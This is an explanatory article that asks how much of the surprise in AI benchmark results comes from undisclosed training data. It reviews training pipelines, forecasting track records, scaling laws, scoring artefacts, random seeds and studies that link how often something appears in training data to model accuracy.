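# How much undisclosed training data explains surprises in AI capabilities

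## What a capability surprise is and what developers keep secret about data

A capability surprise is a gap between the ability an AI model shows and the ability predicted by a stated forecast or a trend fitted to earlier results. Two forecasts of the same thing can differ greatly in accuracy. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey respondent expected models to solve 40% of it by the end of 2025, and they solved 40.7%. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls formally forecasting in August 2025 that models would reach 32% by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September 2026.

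Forecasters like these mostly don't know what went into the models, because the companies that build the strongest ones publish little about their training data, the text and tasks from which a model learns its abilities. This secrecy is an obvious possible cause of forecasting errors, but nobody has directly measured how much of the error it explains.

### How developers make a model

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. A large language model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to predict each next token better. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this and all later stages for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data as well as the model. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents and discarded spam, foreign-language pages, duplicates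 and boilerplate, leaving 9.7 billion. They added academic papers, computer code and a little encyclopedic text, and pretrained the model on about 5.9 trillion tokens.

Next comes a shorter phase that developers call midtraining. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on text selected for particular skills. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total. More than half of them were synthetic, meaning that AI models or programs had written or rewritten the text. One model turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and another rewrote web pages about mathematics into cleaner expositions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this phase yields steeper gains than pretraining, with less data and computation. Developers still include ordinary text, partly because earlier experiments with synthetic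 text alone produced more fabrication and weaker factual knowledge. Olmo 3 then trained briefly on long documents, mainly scientific PDFs, so that it could handle long inputs.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. For the 7-billion-parameter "thinking" version of Olmo 3, which reasons in writing before it answers, the team first used about 2.3 million worked examples. About 83,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, and another company's model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers to those prompts. The team then did preference training on 200,000 prompts, each with a better answer written by a large model and a worse answer written by a very small one.

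Last, developers train the model in reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with an automatic grader that rewards success. Olmo 3's environments contained roughly 105,000 prompts. For mathematics, software compares the model's answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs the program against test cases, and for open-ended chat a second language model scores the response between 0 and 1. The data at this stage therefore consists of problems and a way to grade the answers, and the model itself generates most of the text it learns from.

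The sequence is much the same in Apertus 1.5, an open model from a group of Swiss institutions led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes continued pretraining on text, images and audio, then worked examples, reinforcement learning and preference training. Olmo 3 reverses the last two stages, and recipes often vary in such details. Leading commercial developers presumably follow the same broad outline, but outsiders can only guess at the quantities and contents of their training data.

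### Loss, scaling laws and the data mix

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of one half after "The capital of France is", the loss on that word is −log₂(½), or 1 bit. At a probability of one quarter, it would be 2 bits. Ettinger and colleagues divide the loss on an answer by the answer's length in bytes, so that long and short answers are comparable. "Paris" has five bytes, so a loss of 1 bit is 0.2 bits per byte.

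A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as FrontierMath, where the score is the percentage of problems a model solves. Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what people care about, but they can be useless for small models, which often do no better than chance on mathematics, code or multiple-choice questions even when their loss is already falling. This is why the Olmo team used loss for its small-scale experiments.

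A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss or a score to the resources spent on training. A common form is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the computing power used in training, E a floor that no amount of computing power removes, and a and b constants fitted to past models. With invented numbers: if E is 0, b is 0.05 and a model has a loss of 2.00, ten times the computing power brings the loss to about 1.78 and a hundred times to about 1.59. The fit assumes that everything else about the recipe stays as it was. A developer who changes the data can shift the curve, and an outsider who sees only the computing power will read the shift as a departure from the trend.

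The data mix is the proportion of each kind of data in a training set. Of every 100 tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining, about 76 came from general web pages, 14 from academic PDFs and 7 from code. Mathematical web pages supplied most of the remainder, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied only 0.04. The Olmo 3 team chose these proportions by training many tiny models on different mixes, fitting a regression to predict each task's loss from the mix, and picking the mix with the best predicted average loss. The team had 137 billion tokens of code and trained on 409 billion, so it used each piece of code about three times on average.

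### Three kinds of surprise

Surprises about *pace* occur when abilities in general arrive sooner than forecast. Todd's miss on FrontierMath is an example, because many other forecasts were also too low. He also forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average expert's forecast, but models were already at 53% at the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

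In a *profile* surprise, one ability is far out of line with the rest. The survey that was nearly right about FrontierMath was too low on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. A model's abilities can also be uneven relative to people's. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's score as a number of standard deviations above or below a human average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above average. On a test of visual reasoning, it was 1.02 below. The two figures are meant to illustrate the method, and two benchmarks are weak evidence for a profile, but people who use these systems will recognize the contrast.

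A *jump* occurs when one model performs well above the trend of its predecessors. For example, the best score on FrontierMath was 2% until OpenAI's o3 scored 24%. Jumps are closely related to a dispute over emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability above some model size. Some researchers think such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Others think the abilities only appear sudden because scoring rules give no credit for near misses.

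Hidden data should matter most for a model's profile of skills, since a developer can raise one skill without raising another by changing the mix. Ettinger and colleagues ran two midtraining experiments of 100 billion tokens each. One mix left out mathematics, code and written reasoning, and the model scored 27.5 on their group of mathematics benchmarks. The other mix favoured those kinds of text, and the model scored 60.8. The first model did better on general question answering, scoring 72.5 against 65.9. Someone who knew only the size of the two runs could not have told them apart.

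The evidence on jumps is mixed. Midtraining raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose only from 62.3 to 66.9. Plotted against computing power, the mathematics gain would look like a sudden jump, and the list of midtraining sources would largely explain it. But the same team later extended the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same problems, and its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1. A forecaster who had the complete data but didn't know about the longer training would have missed that gain.

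Surprises about the pace of progress seem the hardest kind to attribute to hidden data. A surprise that spans many abilities and several companies needs a shared cause. That cause could be data, if every developer had secretly been buying or generating much better data at the same time. It could also be more computing power, better algorithms, or misjudgement of the trend. Todd blames misjudgement. He writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, so he forecast something in between. He also misread how scores change. On a steady logarithmic trend, going from 10% to 20% is the same size of step as going from 2% to 4%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, without new access to training data, and reports that his forecasts improved.

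### The claim and its rival

The strong form of the claim tested here is that models are good at what their developers trained them on, so outsiders are surprised mostly because they don't know what the data was. Nick Vincent comes close to this claim in *Two natural allies of a "Data Transparency" agenda*. He observes that forecasters usually plot ability against time, but could instead describe each model by its training data, including the post-training sets and any internal tests that guided its design. He expects such information to be "highly predictive of performance on a given benchmark". If a company hires many expert Python programmers for post-training, its model should get much better at Python tasks, and an outsider who knew of the hiring would expect the improvement. Vincent allows for complications, such as transfer between related fields. He argues from plausibility and does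 not test the claim.

The opposing claim is that models generalise, combining and extending what they have learned to a degree that readers could not work out from a list of the training documents. The most striking evidence is that AI has solved open problems, whose answers were in no training set. According to Todd, it had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known solutions and producing new insights, and had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Still, the training data may have included practice on closely related problems, so these results are weaker evidence against the strong claim than they first seem.

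The Olmo 3 team found that its midtraining pool contained all of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The model scored higher on GSM8K after training on a cleaned version of the data, though a reader of the inventory would have expected the leak to inflate the score. The likely reason, which another open-model team had already suggested for the same result, is that the leaked problems were in a different format from the test. Leaks did inflate scores on several other benchmarks, so an inventory is useful, but it doesn't show how each source affects the model. Even with access to every document, the team needed more than 80 trial runs to find out which mathematics sources helped.

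The disagreement is about the size of the share explained, which is the fraction of squared forecast error that disappears when the forecaster is also given information about the training data. If that information cut a miss of 20 points to 10, the squared error would fall from 400 to 100 and the share explained would be 75%. The strong claim is true only if the share is well above one half, while the rival claim implies that it would be small even with full disclosure.

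### What stays unpublished

Descriptions of commercial training data are short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the 2026 release document for that model, attributes the model's abilities to a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. In the release document for a related model, Claude Opus 5, the contents list gives the same page number for the sections on training data, crowd workers, and usage policy. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 reports the amount of text with a ticked box for more than 10 trillion tokens, and lists contents such as software code, synthetic text, and short and long-form writing.

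Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) found in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that OpenAI's documentation has become less technically detailed over time. The public record of GPT-3 and GPT-4 is based mainly on research papers, while that of later models comes largely from product pages, release notes and safety documents. Openly released models can be downloaded, but Xu and colleagues point out that even the strongest typically come without their data or recipes.

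For a leading model, developers typically do not publish:

- the data mix, or how often each source repeats;
- the contents of midtraining;
- which synthetic data they used, and which models and instructions produced it;
- the datasets they licensed or commissioned from experts;
- how much user conversation went into training;
- the number and subjects of the reinforcement learning environments, how their graders work, and how long the model practised in them.

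## Measuring a surprise before explaining it

To measure a surprise, an analyst needs a dated forecast, written before the result, and a rule for deciding the outcome. A probability distribution is better than a single number because a ten-point miss is much more surprising if the forecaster considered such a score nearly impossible than if they gave a wide range.

### The forecasting record

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of problems from high school mathematics contests, and the best system then scored 6.9% on it. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7%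 on MATH by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 68%. Both results lay in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but slower on one that uses images altered to fool the model.

The forecasters' one excuse was that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He thought the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid another group, Samotsvety, to forecast 2026 MATH scores on a platform without this limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

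However, the size of the MATH miss depends heavily on the closing date. The 50.3% score, from Google's Minerva model, appeared on the day the question closed. One day earlier the best score was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been about six points too high.

The next round of forecasts was more accurate. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares the forecasts he registered in July 2022 with the June 2023 scores. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Systems built on GPT-4 set both records, and OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4's training that Steinhardt could not tell how much mathematics the training data contained. Two forecasts are a small sample, but they show that a forecaster can do well without knowing the training data.

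Other forecasters kept underestimating AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) made predictions about AI and other subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the score that AI later achieved on the MATH benchmark, and domain experts gave 21.4%. For the MMLU benchmark, the probabilities were 7.2% and 25%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. The participants were not cautious about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

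In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found the same ordering. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, was among the most accurate forecasts, and events have moved at 70–90% of its pace. Three of Todd's own formal forecasts were within his intervals, and the two that missed predicted slower progress than occurred. He scored these forecasts himself, but most of the outcomes are public numbers.

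Some forecasts have also been too high. The median respondent to the survey that Epoch AI reviewed overestimated 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. Some staff at the AI Futures Project placed near the top of that survey, but the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff's worst forecasts were overestimates of progress on SWE-bench Verified and on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems.

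| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | 57.1% | 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 (human expert baseline = 1) | Survey median | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | Survey median | 60% | 72.6% |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters on Todd's panel | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
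| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts of language and mathematics benchmarks have therefore usually been too low, sometimes far too low. The survey respondents, most of whom already expected rapid progress, came closest on benchmarks. They had no more access to training data than the superforecasters did, so much of the difference between forecasters must come from how they reason about public information.

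### The share explained

Let y be the score a model achieves. Let x be public information, such as the release date and an estimate of computing power, and let d be information about the training data. A forecaster who has only x predicts f(x), and one who has both predicts f(x,d). In these terms, the share explained is

1 − E[(y − f(x,d))²] / E[(y − f(x))²]

where E means the average over many models and tests.

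Here is an example with invented scores for one model on three tests.

| Test | Score y | Forecast f(x) | Forecast f(x,d) | Squared error without d | Squared error with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70 | 40 | 50 | 900 | 400 |
| Coding | 60 | 50 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 80 | 80 | 70 | 0 | 100 |

The squared errors add up to 1,000 without data information and 500 with it, so the share explained is 50%. Mathematics dominates the result because squaring gives large misses most of the weight. On general knowledge, the extra information made the forecast worse. This could happen if a forecaster saw little encyclopedic text in the training mix and wrongly lowered their prediction. If the information made forecasts worse often enough, the share explained would be negative.

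We can roughly repeat this calculation for a different kind of missing information, an up-to-date revenue figure. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed also asked about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Respondents had started from a figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which reduces the miss from $14.4 billion to $11.2 billion and the squared error from about 207 to 125. The outdated figure would therefore account for about 40% of the squared error. This is one question, not an average, but it shows that an ordinary mistake about a public number can account for a large share of the squared error.

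The answer also depends on how good the public forecast f(x) is. If it makes poor use of x, information about the training data may get credit for correcting errors that a better forecast from x would also have corrected. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in its tournament failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, so an extrapolated trend is a sensible minimum standard for f(x).

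Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how to measure the error of such a trend. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest models' scores on a measure of ability, predicted later models' scores, and recorded the typical error over the next six months. Then they added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Anyone could tell whether a new model was a reasoning model, so the fair denominator for a surprise is the typical error around the pair of lines. Using a single line would make the surprise look larger and leave more for hidden data to explain.

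Another difficulty is that x and d overlap. A developer with a larger budget usually trains on more text, so x already implies part of what d contains. I would count only what d adds after the forecaster has made full use of x as data's contribution, as the formula does.

### More computing power than forecasters assumed

A forecaster can have the right curve and put the wrong amount of computing power into it. The blog Planned Obsolescence points out that both groups in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100–180 million. The blog's own forecast was more than $1 billion by 2025. If that was right, the participants underestimated one of the main causes of progress, since their figure for 2030 was less than a fifth of what the most expensive run would cost by 2025.

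Researchers can check how much of a forecast's error came from wrong assumptions about computing power by putting the amount developers actually used into the forecaster's curve and seeing how much error remains. This check matters because model size strongly predicts benchmark scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed public leaderboard results and found that statistical methods meant to extract distinct abilities from benchmark scores mostly recovered model size.

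Larger models are a good explanation for the 2023 gain on MMLU, and Steinhardt attributes it mainly to them, as he had predicted. They are a weaker explanation for the 2022 gain on MATH. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and warned that progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. Minerva had also trained on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, so data is a serious candidate for explaining the MATH gain.

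### Scoring rules that make progress look sudden

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 11% to 35%. Extending a straight line through the first two scores would give 19% for the third, which is 16 points too low, even though the model improved steadily and nothing unusual happened to its data.

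Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported cases of emergence are artefacts of this kind. Their test was to keep the models' outputs and change the scoring, replacing all-or-nothing rules with measures that give partial credit. Many of the sudden jumps became smooth curves. But some did not. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, note that 8% of the datasets with the sharpest breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, stayed emergent in Schaeffer's analysis. (Another account attributes emergence to a lack of practice on the tested task.)

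Rescoring removes a surprise only for a forecaster who had the smooth measure beforehand, and outsiders rarely have it for a commercial model. People also tend to care about the all-or-nothing result, because a program with one wrong line may not run.

### Abilities that poor prompting hid

A low score sometimes reflects how the testers asked the question. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that the only MATH results available to the 2021 forecasters came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without two techniques that later became standard. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps. In self-consistency, it answers many times and the tester takes the most common answer. The forecasters were extending a trend from scores that understated what models could do.

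The commenter also suggested checking forecasts for new benchmarks against past progress on older ones. On LAMBADA, a language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same rise as on MATH.

The 2023 MATH record gives an idea of the size of the effect. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions to make the steps easier to grade, not to teach it new skills. Steinhardt still attributes about 8 points of the 18-point gain to this training. The system scored 69.6%. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3%, but the contest's rules excluded such tools. A forecaster with a complete list of GPT-4's pretraining data would still have needed to know which of these set-ups would count.

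When the older model is still available, researchers can easily test for hidden ability by running it again with the newer prompts. If its score rises to the surprising level, it already had the ability. The step-by-step training is a harder case because the developers changed the format by adding data.

### Chance

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Developers of large models can rarely afford to repeat a full training run with another seed, so outsiders see only one result and cannot tell how much of it was due to chance.

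Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times on the same task, changing only the random seed. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well on the longer sums and others failing. As the models got larger, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually. But a graph of one model at each size could show a sudden breakthrough or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

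Next they took a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last layers to random values and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or better. A model three times as large reliably reached that level with 10%.

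In these experiments, someone who knew that the mixture contained 10% MMLU questions would know that the result was uncertain, but could not say which group a given model would join. Knowing that the result is uncertain is still better than making a confident wrong forecast. The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in Pythia, a family of language models with ten training runs at each size, each using a different random seed. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence correctly. All ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models generally learned earlier in training. The probability of the correct token stayed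 very low and then rose abruptly.

The researchers traced the rise to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect a model's next prediction. They inserted attention patterns from just after the rise into a version of the same model from just before it. The earlier version then showed most of the ability, so it had been missing little besides those patterns.

Chance limits how much of a surprise undisclosed training data can explain. Suppose a training recipe produces a model that scores 80 half the time and 0 the other half. The best possible forecast is 40, which is always off by 40. The average squared error is therefore 1,600, even for a forecaster who has read every training document. If the average squared error was 2,000 without information about the data, disclosure could explain at most 20% of it.

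This ceiling is probably much higher than the one for leading models. All the Pythia models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and in both studies larger models succeeded more reliably. Chance is most plausible when one model suddenly acquires one narrow skill that similar models lack. It is a poor explanation for the general pace of progress, because luck would make forecasts too high about as often as too low, and it would not help several companies' models for 18 months in a row.

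## Checking whether data frequency predicts a capability

Hidden training data may explain any part of a surprise that remains after a forecaster has accounted for computing power, scoring rules, prompting and chance. The simplest property of the data to check is data frequency, how often a term, fact or concept occurs in it. If models do well on things that occur often in their training data, someone with the counts could predict which questions a model would answer correctly.

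### How to run the test

A researcher needs a model with a public training corpus and a set of test questions. She counts how often each question's important terms appear in the corpus, groups the questions by count, and plots the model's accuracy in each group against the logarithm of the count. A rising line shows that accuracy correlates with frequency. To test whether the text causes the accuracy, she trains the model again without the documents relevant to some of the questions, then compares the two versions on those questions.

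Counting is difficult because the corpora are so large. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts phrases of any length in a trillion tokens. It relies on a suffix array. A suffix is all the text from some position to the end of the corpus, and the array lists every suffix in alphabetical order. For the corpus "the cat saw the dog", the list is:

1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
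4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

Every occurrence of "the" starts a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other, here in places 4 and 5, so the count is 2. A program can find the first and last match by repeatedly halving the list. For a trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 steps.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) used this engine to build OLMoTrace, which finds long, unusual phrases in a model's answer and shows the training documents that contain them word for word. It searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds per answer. In one example, the model solved a competition mathematics problem, and one line of its calculation also appeared in the post-training data. The team warns that a match does not show the document caused the answer. A model that can do the calculation might well write the same line without having seen it.

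Phrase counts work poorly for facts, which people can word in many ways. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) instead used entity linking, software that identifies the person, place or thing a piece of text refers to. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the paper counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. Counting only one of the two entities is simpler, but those counts did not predict accuracy on questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents.

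### Four early studies

The idea that frequency predicts ability comes largely from four studies published between 2022 and 2024. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested arithmetic in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They counted how often each number below 100 occurs in the Pile, GPT-J's 800-gigabyte training corpus. They then gave the model a few worked examples and asked it to multiply each number below 100 by the numbers from 1 to 50.

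On multiplication, the model's accuracy was 71 to 78 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth, depending on how many worked examples it saw. On addition, where it got about 90% of answers right, the gap was 15 to 17 points. A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but accuracy on these two differed by more than 20 points. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

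Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Part of the gap probably comes from easier arithmetic, since common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easy regardless of how often 10 appears in the training data.

Kandpal's team tested factual questions on several families of models, including BLOOM. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly when they had about 10 relevant documents, and above 55% when they had about 10,000. The team also ran the retraining test. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages, then chose 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus. A second model, trained on the remaining documents, did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly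 on questions that had few to begin with.

This is good evidence that training on documents about a fact causes a model to recall it. But it does not show how much a tenfold change in the number of documents matters, because the team deleted all the relevant ones. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Deleting a random 30% of the first model's corpus would have made the comparison cleaner.

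In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in 10 models that match images to captions and 24 that generate images from text. The 4,029 concepts they tested included objects, such as goldfish, and activities, such as brushing teeth. They counted a training example toward a concept only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image, because in 5–36% of examples, depending on the dataset, the caption and image had no concept in common.

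Performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the concept's frequency in the training data. To check whether this was only because common concepts have more training images that closely resemble the test images, the researchers tested a model trained on a set of 200 million images with the 50 million most similar ones removed. Its scores were much lower, but they still rose with frequency.

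The fourth study shows that frequency matters only for models large enough to use the data. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same data in the same order. Models with fewer than about a billion parameters did badly at arithmetic and trivia no matter how often the relevant terms occurred. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, a correlation between frequency and accuracy appeared after about 45% of training. Someone with the entire corpus who tested only the small models would have concluded that frequency was irrelevant.

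### How far wrong a count can put a forecast

BLOOM's accuracy on trivia rose by about 30 points as the number of relevant documents grew from 10 to 10,000, which is three tenfold increases. That is about 10 points for each. Within this range, a rough formula is

accuracy (%) = 15 + 10·log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of relevant documents. Suppose a forecaster cannot see the corpus and guesses that a typical question has 100 relevant documents. The formula gives a forecast of 35%.

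| True number of documents | Accuracy from the formula | Error of the 35% forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 10 points too high | 100 |
| 100 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 10 points too low | 100 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 20 points too low | 400 |

A tenfold error in the count therefore shifts the forecast by 10 points, and a hundredfold error shifts it by 20. Smaller errors have little effect. If the developer used twice as many relevant documents as the forecaster assumed, accuracy would be only 3 points higher than forecast.

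For a whole benchmark, the direction of the errors also matters. If the forecaster's counts are ten times too high for half the questions and ten times too low for the rest, the errors cancel and the forecast total score is about right. The forecast misses by 10 points only if the counts are too low nearly everywhere, for example because the developer secretly collected ten times as much text on the whole subject.

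This makes frequency a poor explanation for the largest surprises. The 2022 forecast for the MATH benchmark was nearly 38 points too low. To explain that error at this slope, the forecaster would have to have underestimated the amount of mathematical text by a factor of more than 5,000. That figure is only a rough guide to scale, because MATH is not a test of recall and slopes differ between models, but an underestimate that large seems implausible.

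The slope also compares one model's accuracy on different questions, while most surprises concern the difference between one model and the next. On trivia questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. All the BLOOM models were trained on the same corpus, so data frequency cannot explain that difference.

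### Newer tests of factual recall

Later work confirmed the relation for facts and measured it more closely. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) describes a team that spent $560,000 training three models of up to 13 billion parameters so that it would know exactly what was in the data. The team tested these and one other open model on 12,468 facts, and counted the paragraphs in the data that mentioned both each fact's subject and its answer.

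The team measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted line accounts for. Using the counts alone, R² was between 0.68 and 0.75. The researchers then allowed for how specific the connection was. They argue that Apple's headquarters is harder for a model to recall than NVIDIA's because "Apple" appears in so many unrelated contexts. Their measure is

I(s,o) = P(s,o) · log[P(s,o) / (P(s)·P(o))]

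where P(s) is the proportion of paragraphs that mention the subject, P(o) the proportion that mention the answer, and P(s,o) the proportion that mention both. The fraction compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance.

In an example with invented numbers, two companies each appear alongside their home city in one paragraph per million, and each city appears in one paragraph per 10,000. The first company's name appears in one paragraph per thousand, so the fraction is 10. The second's appears in one per 100,000, so the fraction is 1,000. With base-10 logarithms, the second company's score is three times as high, although both companies appear with their cities equally often. With this measure and an adjustment for model size, R² rose to between 0.84 and 0.86.

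These values are higher than they would be for single facts, because the researchers averaged the accuracy of facts with similar counts before calculating R². For individual facts, the mean squared error was about 0.05 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1, so a typical prediction was wrong by about 22 percentage points. The more elaborate measure reduced the squared error by only 15–18% compared with plain counts. The researchers also fitted the lines after testing the models, so a forecaster would have to use a line fitted to an earlier model without knowing whether it still applied.

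*LMEnt* (2025) also reports that a model with a billion parameters recalled frequent facts better than rare ones. *NanoKnow* (2026) adds evidence that a model often fails to recall a fact it has read. The researchers tested small open models on factual questions, then gave them a passage from their training data that contained the answer. On one set of questions, the passage multiplied the accuracy of the smallest models by 2.4 and that of the largest by 1.9.

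### Where frequency stops predicting

Factual recall is the most favourable case for the theory. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) used the Pythia models to compare factual recall (TriviaQA) with academic questions (MMLU), translation from European languages, and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The researchers first checked that no long passages from the tests appeared in the Pile. They then searched it for pairs of related phrases, one from the question and one from the correct answer, and counted the documents that contained both.

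They compared these counts with the models' scores. They also compared the probability a model gave to a phrase in the answer with the probability implied by the counts. If the two probabilities rise and fall together, the model is reproducing patterns in its training text.

| Task | Score rises with the count | Model's probabilities follow the counts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yes | Yes, and more closely in larger models |
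| MMLU | Yes, with a lot of noise | Yes, but less closely in larger models |
| Translation | Yes, across six languages | No significant relation |
| GSM8K | Yes, less clearly in the largest models | No significant relation |

Even on TriviaQA, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was moderate, at a little over 0.35. In translation, larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in a training document. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memory for simple factual questions and on generalisation for harder tasks.

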